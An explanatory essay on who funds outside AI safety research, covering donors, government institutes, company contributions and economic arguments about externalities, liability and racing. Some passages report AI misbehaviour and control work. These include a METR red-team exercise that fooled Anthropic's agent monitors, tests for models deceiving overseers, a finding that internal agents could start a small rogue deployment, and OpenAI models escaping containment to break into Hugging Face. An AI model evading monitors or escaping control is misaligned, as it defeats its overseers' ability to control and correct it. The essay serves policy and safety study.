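# Should frontier AI companies pay for the safety research they get from outside organisations?

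## What do AI companies get from outside safety organisations, and who pays for it?

Frontier AI companies, which people in the field also call labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have their own safety staff but also rely on people at charities, universities, government institutes and a handful of commercial firms. Much of this outside work is alignment research or evaluation. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to detect when they do not. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. An outside evaluator is an organisation that assesses a company's models or safety practices without being part of the company.

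Charitable donors and governments pay for much of this work, while the companies use the results and sell the products that make it necessary. Few people outside the field took much interest in this arrangement until the autumn of 2026. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord, which President Trump unveiled. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge did not specify who would pay. Anthropic had conceded the same month that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", in a statement quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

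### What the companies receive

The most familiar service is model testing. An evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and studies its responses. Some tests measure dangerous skills, such as hacking or biology that could help someone build a weapon. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Developers use the results when deciding whether and how to release a model. A developer that finds a model very good at hacking can make it refuse such requests from the general public, NPR explains, and a developer that catches a model lying can disclose the behaviour or postpone the launch. Companies also run tests like these in-house, but outsiders add specialist knowledge and ways of probing a model that the company's own staff have not thought of.

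OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside teams tested GPT-5 before its launch. They examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, measured the model's "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can finish alone. SecureBio provided a virology test. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of the model, in some cases with the safety measures switched off, and let several of them read the text in which the model reasons before it answers. It used their results to supplement the tests it runs under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

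Outsiders also test the safeguards around a model, which shows the company what weaknesses to fix before a real model finds them. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, attacking the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would a model's reasoning. In October 2026 METR's *Updates* announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a number of new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

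Governments and the public, as well as the companies, learn from outside safety research. METR used its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write a Frontier Risk Report, which it published for the public in May 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Governments and the public do not pay for the companies' safety work, and they may want research that the companies would not have commissioned. It is therefore less obvious how much of the cost the companies should pay than it would be if, say, a security firm tested a bank's website and reported only to the bank.

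Outside tests give a company useful evidence about its AI systems, but not enough to certify that they are safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

Companies can also have their own reasoning reviewed. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out how much danger it thinks its models pose and why, and METR publishes its own judgement of the argument. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, on subjects such as sabotage by AI models and the automation of AI research. In these cases the reviewer has to decide whether the company's evidence supports the company's conclusion, but does not have to build a test.

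One of the clearest records of a company using outside advice comes from gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, so OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by retraining it to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment and skill to repeat an experiment of that size, so OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to criticise the method instead. Over several weeks, it gave them details of the retraining and the evaluation runs. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

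Companies can use published methods and tools without a contract. The best example is more a management method than alignment research in the strict sense. METR says it prototyped an approach in which a developer plans its safeguards around measured capabilities, testing the model regularly and strengthening protections as it becomes able to do more dangerous things. METR described such policies publicly in September 2023. By February 2025, its list of companies with published frontier safety policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. This is METR's account of its own influence, and the companies' staff wrote the policies themselves. But because METR had published the idea, the companies did not have to pay for it and could not easily have been made to.

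Outside organisations also give away software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, offers Inspect, a free platform for building and running evaluations. The British science ministry calls it an international reference point in its annual report (DSIT, 2026). METR has released Hawk, which runs evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Because companies can download these tools without being invoiced, there is no good record of how much they save.

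Frontier AI companies also get trained staff from outside organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the record of a grant of £845,790 (a little over $1 million) that the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025. The recipient, known as ARENA, teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in AI alignment, some of which are at frontier companies. A company that hires an ARENA graduate gets an engineer whose specialist training a donor has paid for and who can start work on its models straight away.

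People also move from AI companies to the organisations that evaluate their models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Anyone who wants to charge the companies for hiring people from nonprofits would have to give them some credit for training people who now check their work.

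### Donors

Many of the examples above involve METR's staff, so its accounts help show who pays for this work. METR started as the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023. In October 2024 it announced its first large grant, which came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. Its tax filing for that year, which appears in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows contributions of $13.6 million, or 99.7 per cent of its revenue, and no income from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, and kept the remaining $5.4 million.

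The sums then grew quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026: measuring capabilities, assessing risk, and monitoring. On 14 August 2026, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

News coverage has compared that figure with the $13.6 million of 2024, but the $71 million is a total of commitments, which donors may pay over several years and with conditions on the later instalments. The six months in METR's notice refers to the time it took to secure the commitments and doesn't indicate how long the money has to last. If donors pay the full amount within a year, METR's income will be about five times what it was in 2024. If they spread it over three years, it would come to about $24 million a year, less than double the 2024 figure. Either would be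 remarkable growth for an organisation that, according to CNBC, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Hiring may be a tighter constraint than money, since Barnes has said that METR struggles to find enough researchers despite what it has raised.

METR's listed donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool money from several donors, such as Longview Philanthropy's. They also include the AI Security Institute, so British taxpayers help fund METR. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies.

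That last policy had an odd result in the summer of 2026, when METR's donors paid for part of OpenAI's investigation into an accident involving its own models. The models had escaped their containment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to help establish what had happened, and METR took no payment for it, as CNBC reported. OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, but METR prefers not to take it.

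The largest donor with published figures is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It directs the fortune behind the foundation Good Ventures and, increasingly, money from other donors, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts at over $200 million that year across all its causes. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. An older total of $336 million since 2017, which still circulates, is out of date because the 2025 commitments alone exceed it.

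The $1 billion also consists of commitments, which cover technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which means drawing people into the subject and training them. Some of that work will end up inside a company's products, some will interest only governments or other researchers, and some will come to nothing. The $1 billion is therefore an upper limit on any subsidy to AI companies through this one funder, and is probably well above the actual amount.

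Smaller donors matter to particular organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for other donors to make, is one of METR's listed supporters. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the fund's 2025 round at about $34 million, with about 86 per cent going to AI. The percentage is approximate because the 89 organisations were sorted by looking at their websites.

### Governments

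The British government is the clearest example of a state paying directly for evaluation. The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page. It tests leading models before and after release, and works with the companies to improve their safety and security. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT, and had access agreements with the major developers. The companies get a second opinion from people with national-security expertise, some of whom have held senior posts in the industry. The Treasury pays because ministers want to understand the risks for themselves, and that reason would hold even if no company read the results.

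In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the Institute an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed the sum after the Budget speech. The announcement gives no period for the funding. Spread over one year, it would nearly triple the Institute's annual budget, while over four years it would increase it by a little less than half.

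The Institute also pays for outside research, with more than £15 million of its own grant funding. The Alignment Project, a grant programme it leads with a coalition of partners, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, when the Institute put the programme's total funding at £27 million. That total includes the partners' money, so it cannot all be counted as public spending.

### The companies

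The companies pay for some outside work. OpenAI says it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for staff who will work inside the company as evaluators, though it says it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, also reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, a British evaluator.

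Much of what companies give, however, is model access, free use of models, or computing power rather than money. Free use usually comes as tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, by which companies meter and bill the use of their models. An evaluator who runs hundreds of AI agents on long tasks uses a great many tokens. METR takes no cash from the AI companies, but it uses what it calls significant free tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

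In-kind support is hard to value. Tokens with a list price of $1 million are worth that much to an evaluator who would otherwise have bought them, but the company that gives them away bears only the cost of running the computers, plus whatever it could have earned from the same machines. Evaluators also cannot use tokens to pay salaries, which were half of METR's spending in 2024. Access to an unreleased model has no list price because nobody can buy it. The evaluator cannot do without that access, but the company must provide it if it wants the test done, so providing it does not count as paying for the test.

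OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, HM Treasury announced in October 2026. This is the largest published gift of this kind, and the full amount would be three times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. But the credits are for using the companies' models, not for checking them. The final amount is also not fixed, and the gift could cost the two companies much less than £200 million.

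The main published sums are as follows.

| Who pays | For what | Sum | Date | What kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundations and donors** | | | | | |
| METR's donors | METR's general work | $13.6 million | 2024 | Contributions in a tax filing | ProPublica |
| METR's donors | METR's future work | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Commitments | METR |
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | 2024 | Commitments | Coefficient Giving |
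| Coefficient Giving | The same | $351 million | 2025 | Commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Forecast of commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| Donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several causes, about 86% AI | About $34 million | 2025 | Recommended grants | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* |
| **Governments** | | | | | |
| UK government | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Current budget | Annual funding | AI Security Institute |
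| UK government | AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | October 2026 | Promise, no period stated | HM Treasury |
| UK government and partners | Alignment Project grants | £27 million | February 2026 | Total funding of the programme | AI Security Institute |
| **Companies** | | | | | |
| AI Safety Fund | Grants to 11 recipients | Over $5 million | One round of grants | Grants | Frontier Model Forum |
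| OpenAI | Outside assessors | Not published | Policy as of November 2025 | Cash or credits | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Accenture's evaluators | Not published | September 2026 | Cash | CNBC |
| Several AI companies | Tokens and access for METR | Not published | Continuing | In kind | METR |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million | October 2026 | In kind, promised | HM Treasury |

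The column's total would be meaningless because it would mix annual budgets with funding promised over unknown periods and count some money more than once. For instance, the AI Security Institute's support for METR appears in both the Institute's budget and METR's donations.

Most of the missing information is about what the companies contribute. OpenAI has published the principles on which it pays assessors, but not who accepts payment or how much they receive. Neither the price of Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture nor the value of the free tokens METR receives is public. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, does not list every grant either, and an *AI safety funder bulletin* counted only the public ones because it had no total for the rest. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of outside safety work the companies already fund. The largest published sums of cash come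 from donors and the British state, and the companies' largest published contribution is in credits. That pattern could change somewhat if the companies published the missing figures.

The leading labs have each raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, according to CNBC. This money is investors' capital, not revenue or profit, and most of it is intended for building and running models. Still, a company that had raised only $20 billion would have raised about 280 times what METR's donors promised in their record six months.

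## In what sense is safety a cost that AI companies push onto others?

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. When deciding how much to produce, the owner counts the cost of coal and labour but not the neighbours' laundry bills, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay those too. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that impose costs on others. A tax equal to the damage the smoke does would give the owner a reason to count that damage as well.

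Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that this kind of harm has two causes. A factory's smoke dirties no washing if nobody hangs any out nearby. If the two sides could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the arrangement with the lowest total cost, and the law would decide only who paid whom. Where bargaining is expensive, Coase wanted lawmakers to compare the costs of the possible arrangements before assuming that the factory must change. Bargaining is impossible for the worst AI risks, because the people at risk include almost everyone. But comparing costs still puts much of the burden on the companies, because they decide how to train a model, who may use it and when to release it. A hospital that fears an AI-assisted cyberattack controls none of those things.

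The governments of the OECD, a club of rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972. The original version required polluters to pay for preventing and controlling pollution to the standard the authorities had set, but not for the damage done by the remaining pollution. Later versions often include that damage.

### Risk and knowledge

Some of what people call AI safety is not an externality, because customers pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is embarrassed or fined. A safer model is therefore worth more to the agency, and the supplier can charge more for it even if no court would hold the supplier responsible. The supplier may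 still invest too little in safety, because the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain over the price. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors like this, but not catastrophes.

The harms that most worry safety researchers fall largely on people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who bears costs that do not appear in the developer's accounts. Victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus would have even less connection to the company. Such harms are negative externalities, and the standard remedy is to charge the company.

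Safety knowledge is a positive externality. If a researcher publishes a better way to detect deception in AI models, every developer can use it at once, and the researcher can't easily exclude those who haven't paid. Economists call this a public good. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that alignment tools are hard to profit from because others can copy them once they are released. The researcher also has to spend most of the money before anyone knows whether the idea works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied for both reasons, and that public grants remain essential.

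The usual remedy for a positive externality is a subsidy, usually funded by taxpayers. So safety research being a public good explains why someone other than the researcher should pay for it, but not why AI companies in particular should. The case for charging them has to rest on the risk they create or the use they make of the research.

### A worked example

Suppose a company spends s billion dollars on safety, and the probability of a serious accident is then 0.01·e^(−s), where e is about 2.718. With no spending the probability is 1 per cent, and each billion removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

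An accident would cost the company itself $100 billion. Its expected loss is the probability of an accident times that damage, or e^(−s) billion dollars, so the company wants to minimize its safety spending plus its expected loss, s + e^(−s). The slope of that sum is 1 − e^(−s), which is zero when s is zero and positive for any larger s. The first dollar of safety spending saves the company one dollar of expected loss, and every later dollar saves less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing.

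The same accident would cost other people $900 billion. If we count everyone's losses, the sum to minimise is s + 10·e^(−s), which is smallest when s is ln 10, or about $2.3 billion.

| Safety spending ($bn) | Probability of an accident | Spending plus company's expected loss ($bn) | Others' expected loss ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.37% | 1.37 | 3.31 | 4.68 |
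| 2.3 | 0.10% | 2.40 | 0.90 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 4.02 | 0.16 | 4.18 |

Raising safety spending from nothing to $2.3 billion would leave the company $1.4 billion worse off and everybody else $8.1 billion better off. The company can therefore know the odds exactly and still spend nothing. Spending can also be too high, since at $4 billion the extra safety costs more than it saves.

Suppose four companies would each lose $300 billion in an accident, leaving aside any losses to outsiders, and all rely on the same published research. If they spend a total of S billion dollars on that research, each has an expected loss of 3·e^(−S) billion dollars. A company acting alone will spend more only while another dollar saves it at least a dollar, which stops when 3·e^(−S) equals 1. The four companies' total spending is then ln 3, or about $1.1 billion, and one of them might well pay all of it. Their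 joint expected loss is 12·e^(−S) billion dollars, so if they decided together they would spend ln 12, or about $2.5 billion.

All four companies would gain from the larger sum. With equal shares, each company's spending and expected loss would total about $0.87 billion, compared with an average of $1.27 billion when they act separately. But if three of them paid their shares and the fourth paid nothing, the fourth's total would be only $0.47 billion. Each company is therefore tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from something while leaving others to pay for it. No formula can settle whether real AI companies give in to that temptation.

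Even if the $300 billion already includes full compensation for every outsider who gets hurt, the four companies would spend only $1.1 billion, because each would ignore how its research benefits the other three. Making companies pay for harm therefore does not fix the shortage of shared research. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor who wants AI developers to pay for whatever harm they cause, expects most of them to underinvest in alignment research even then. He looks to prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy to fund the rest.

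In the example, a subsidy of 75 cents on every dollar of research would raise the total to $2.5 billion. Taxpayers could fund it, or the four companies could through a compulsory contribution. The second option seems fairer here because only the companies gain from the research. In reality, governments and the public gain too, so the fair split is less obvious.

### Charges that make a company more careful, and charges that only raise money

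Suppose the government makes the company in the single-company example pay a fixed $1 billion a year into a research fund. Its costs become 1 + s + e^(−s), which is still smallest when s is zero, so the payment does not make the company any more careful. Tsoy describes the same effect in the pricing of AI models, where a fee for each token makes customers use the model less but a flat subscription does not.

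With $2.3 billion, the fund could still reduce the accident probability to 0.1 per cent without any change in the company's priorities, if outside research were as effective as the company's own efforts. But outside researchers cannot postpone a company's launch or switch on a monitor inside it. Their work may also replace what the company would have done anyway. A company with $300 billion at stake would spend $1.1 billion on safety without the fund. If the fund supplied $1 billion of equally useful research, the company could cut its own spending to $0.1 billion and run the same risk as before.

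By contrast, a charge that rises with the risk makes the company more careful. If the company must pay $900 billion multiplied by the accident probability, its costs become s + 10·e^(−s), and it chooses to spend $2.3 billion on safety and pay a charge of $0.9 billion. It would make the same choice whether the government spent the $0.9 billion on research or destroyed it, because the company is responding to how the charge varies with the risk.

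Nobody can directly measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles derive the taxes that would lead developers to the best outcome, but stress how hard they would be to apply when people disagree about the risk and when limited liability shields developers from large losses. Governments could instead tax something easier to measure. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data centres' electricity use, carbon emissions, and the number of computing operations. A tax on computing might well slow a company down, but it would not reward care, because two companies that used the same amount of computing would pay the same tax whatever safeguards they had.

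Some taxes on AI are not meant to reduce harm by putting a price on it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a case for using tax revenue to strengthen the government's capacity to regulate, which can reduce harm indirectly. A flat contribution to safety research is similar, and its supporters should defend it by what the money buys. It could act partly as a charge on risk if companies paid less when their safeguards held up against a test attack by an outsider, such as the one METR's researcher mounted inside Anthropic. Companies would then save money by improving their safeguards, but they would also save money if the test became easier.

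### Liability as an alternative

Courts can make companies compensate the people they harm. This has an advantage over a tax, because the government does not have to estimate the risk beforehand. If the company in the example knew it would have to pay the full $900 billion, it would estimate the risk itself and spend $2.3 billion on safety.

But the company can't pay $900 billion that it doesn't have. If the $100 billion it would lose in the accident is everything it owns, the court has nothing left to take, and the company goes back to spending nothing on safety. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that the law of compensation cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms larger than its own value, and that regulation has to address those harms. The sums could be very large.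 Friedman quotes estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly finds that as a firm's actual liability approaches zero, its spending on checking its AI systems falls to the lowest feasible level.

Lawyers disagree about which kind of liability would work best. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil favours strict liability, the kind that applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and argues that negligence is too hard to prove when nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic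 Harm Act*, which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, partly because of the judgment-proof problem. A developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would do $5 trillion of damage if it chose the more profitable way and $1 trillion if it chose the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would ruin it. Negligence gives it a reason to choose the less damaging release, because a jury might then find that it had been careful and not hold it liable.

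If the whole $1,000 billion of damage in the worked example falls on outsiders, the company loses only what a court takes from it. Under strict liability, a company with $400 billion would spend ln 4, or about $1.4 billion, on safety, and its total expected cost would be $2.39 billion. Under a negligence rule that demands $2.3 billion of safety spending, it would spend the full amount, because doing so frees it from liability and is slightly cheaper. A company with $300 billion would not, because its expected cost is lower if it spends less on safety and accepts the risk of ruin. A negligence rule therefore secures full care from some companies that would underspend under strict liability, but not from those with too few assets. It also requires the court to know the right amount of care, which is hard when the technical problem is unsolved.

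Weil also suggests getting round the limit through punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss. Courts could award them when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then still have the money to pay for the risk it took. How much this achieves depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there were a thousand for every catastrophe, courts could cover harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they could cover only ten times that loss. There might be no near misses at all if an AI system were clever enough to behave well until it could do great damage.

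Liability can also directly harm safety research. Ramakrishnan observes that a company that investigates its product's dangers creates evidence for people who may later sue it, and evidence that it knew of a risk can expose it to punitive damages. Disclosing its findings to outsiders carries the same danger. He thinks strict liability would at best solve part of the problem, because juries would still punish a company more heavily for what it knew. He concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to ensure that companies investigate. I find no comparable drawback in a contribution to independent research, which does not depend on a company's willingness to investigate its own product.

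### Making rivals liable for the rest

Friedman, writing as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes to deal with the judgment-proof problem through shared residual liability. The company that caused a disaster would pay until its money ran out, and the other frontier AI companies would together pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which competitors help pay a failed insurer's claims. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

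In the single-company example, the company that might cause the accident still has only $100 billion to lose, so its own incentive to be careful does not change. But its rivals now face the other $900 billion. Spending $2.3 billion on safety at the dangerous company would cut the rivals' expected bill by $8.1 billion, so they would gain by pressing it, or even paying it, to be careful. Friedman expects the companies to monitor each other, agree on common safety practices and share alignment tools. This is Coase's bargain, but it is far more feasible because it involves a handful of companies instead of the entire public.

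Making rivals pay for the harm a company causes may create moral hazard, because people take more risks when others will pay for the consequences. Friedman answers that companies too poor to pay the damages they would owe already take such risks at the public's expense, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object. Requiring the responsible company to spend all its own money first would limit the problem. The government could treat the rivals' payments as loans if it wanted to keep that company in business, perhaps because the company was close to an important safety discovery.

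The formula for the shares seems a weaker part of the scheme. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a company is, so a company that doubled its safety spending would owe the same share as before. Rivals would also need to see a good deal of each other's confidential work to monitor it properly. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to remove doubt about their agreements. A $16 trillion disaster could exhaust the whole industry's resources. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely find the first company liable.

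It also would not fully solve the shortage of shared research. Pooling the four companies' losses gives each a reason to publish a useful discovery, since each would bear part of the cost of a rival's accident. But each would bear only a quarter of the total loss, and would still stop contributing when the pot reached $1.1 billion. The companies would need an agreement to pay to reach $2.5 billion. Chen and Hua find a related limit in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, which models products such as self-driving cars. A well-designed liability rule can bring about the right research into ordinary risks, but not fully efficient research into extreme ones.

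### What competition adds

The worked example leaves out the race between companies. Several recent economic models focus on this race, and their results suggest that paying for more safety research would reduce the danger less than one might hope.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much computing power to use to make their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If the labs decided together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over time) would be enough to offset the delay in profits. A lab that decides alone requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, which accounts for 0.5 points of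 the difference. Another 7.5 points arise because a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning the market.

With these numbers, the racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the probability is 6 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. These choices make the size of the result less trustworthy than its direction. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, a racing lab demands 1.7 points and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent.

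Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profit and leaves out losses to the rest of the world. The externality in this model is therefore the harm that labs impose on each other, and harm to the public is additional. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise assumes that the danger falls equally on every competitor, unlike the usual case in which a polluter escapes the harm it causes. A company's own fear of disaster evidently does not guarantee that it will slow down.

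Gan calculates that making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by going faster, and the risk would end up at 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Most of the gain remains, so the result is a reason to combine research funding with some restraint on speed, rather than to stop funding research.

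*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms advancing alongside a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. In one version, racing remains a stable outcome even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though the technology has a negative expected value to them. A company in that position might sincerely want more safety and still not pay for it unless the others did too.

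### Do the benefits of AI cancel the bill?

Unlike a factory's smoke, an AI model may help many people who never pay for it. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for this reason, since it makes developers bear all the costs of their activity when they receive only part of the benefits. For example, a model that answers questions about safe doses of a medicine will help most of the people who ask. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the model refuse all such questions.

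An English judge gave the classic reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a fire started by sparks from a traction engine. He said that if the engine was profitable, its owner ought to compensate the victim, and if it could not earn enough to pay for the damage, it ought not to be running. Ramakrishnan thinks this relies too much on markets, and cites vaccines, which liability has probably driven off the market at times despite their great value to the public. The legal economist Steven Shavell would charge an activity for its harms and separately subsidise it for its benefits to outsiders. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could design subsidies precise enough to encourage the right answer to each kind of question.

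Suppose that the AI in the worked example is worth $50 billion to people who pay nothing for it, and that this value doesn't depend on how much the company spends on safety. The best amount of safety spending is then still $2.3 billion, but the benefits matter to the decision whether to build the AI at all. With a full risk charge, the company's safety spending, its own expected loss and the charge come to $3.3 billion. If the company expected to earn only $3 billion, it would give up a project worth far more than that to the world, and a subsidy would make sense. So the benefits of AI can justify helping a company that could not otherwise afford to be safe, but they don't justify letting a company that can afford it leave the cost to others.

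The objection is also weaker against a contribution to research than against liability, because a company that pays a fixed sum into a fund has no new reason to make its model refuse medical questions. But as noted earlier, the contribution does not make the company more careful either.

If AI companies paid for outside safety research, they would pass some of the cost on to users in higher prices, as Weil expects them to do with the cost of liability. Heavy users would pay more than people who hardly use AI, which seems fairer than charging every taxpayer equally. But people who never buy AI services also benefit from safety research, because it makes them less likely to suffer an accident. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds a case in most scenarios for spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even ignoring future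 generations. A public interest that large is a reasonable argument for some public funding.

The polluter-pays principle is strongest for work on a company's own product. OpenAI created the need for SecureBio's virology test of GPT-5 by building the model, and the test closely resembles the pollution controls that the OECD had in mind in 1972. The principle applies less clearly to a method for detecting deception in any AI model. Governments, universities and future companies could all use such a method, and it would be worth having even if one of today's developers closed tomorrow. It is reasonable to ask today's companies for part of the cost, since their products make the research urgent, but the principle does not show how much they should pay.

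## Are AI companies free-riding on outside researchers?

The polluter-pays principle concerns what a company owes for the risk it creates. An accusation of free-riding is narrower: that the company takes work it would otherwise have paid for and leaves the bill to someone else. That is true only if

- the company benefits from the work,
- it does not pay for it,
- it would otherwise have to do the work itself or buy it, and
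- the provider would accept payment.

If a company would have gone without a test, a donor who paid for it added some safety but didn't save the company any money. It is also hard to blame a company for not paying an evaluator who refuses its money. But a company that isn't free-riding could still owe money for the risks it imposes on others, as a polluter does.

| Outside work | Does the company benefit? | Is it free to the company? | Would the company otherwise do or buy it? | Would the provider take payment? | Is it free-riding? |
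|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid testing before release | Yes | Yes, apart from tokens and access | Increasingly | METR would not; some others do | Not if the evaluator refuses payment |
| Government testing | Yes | Yes | Some of it | Only if ministers chose to charge | No |
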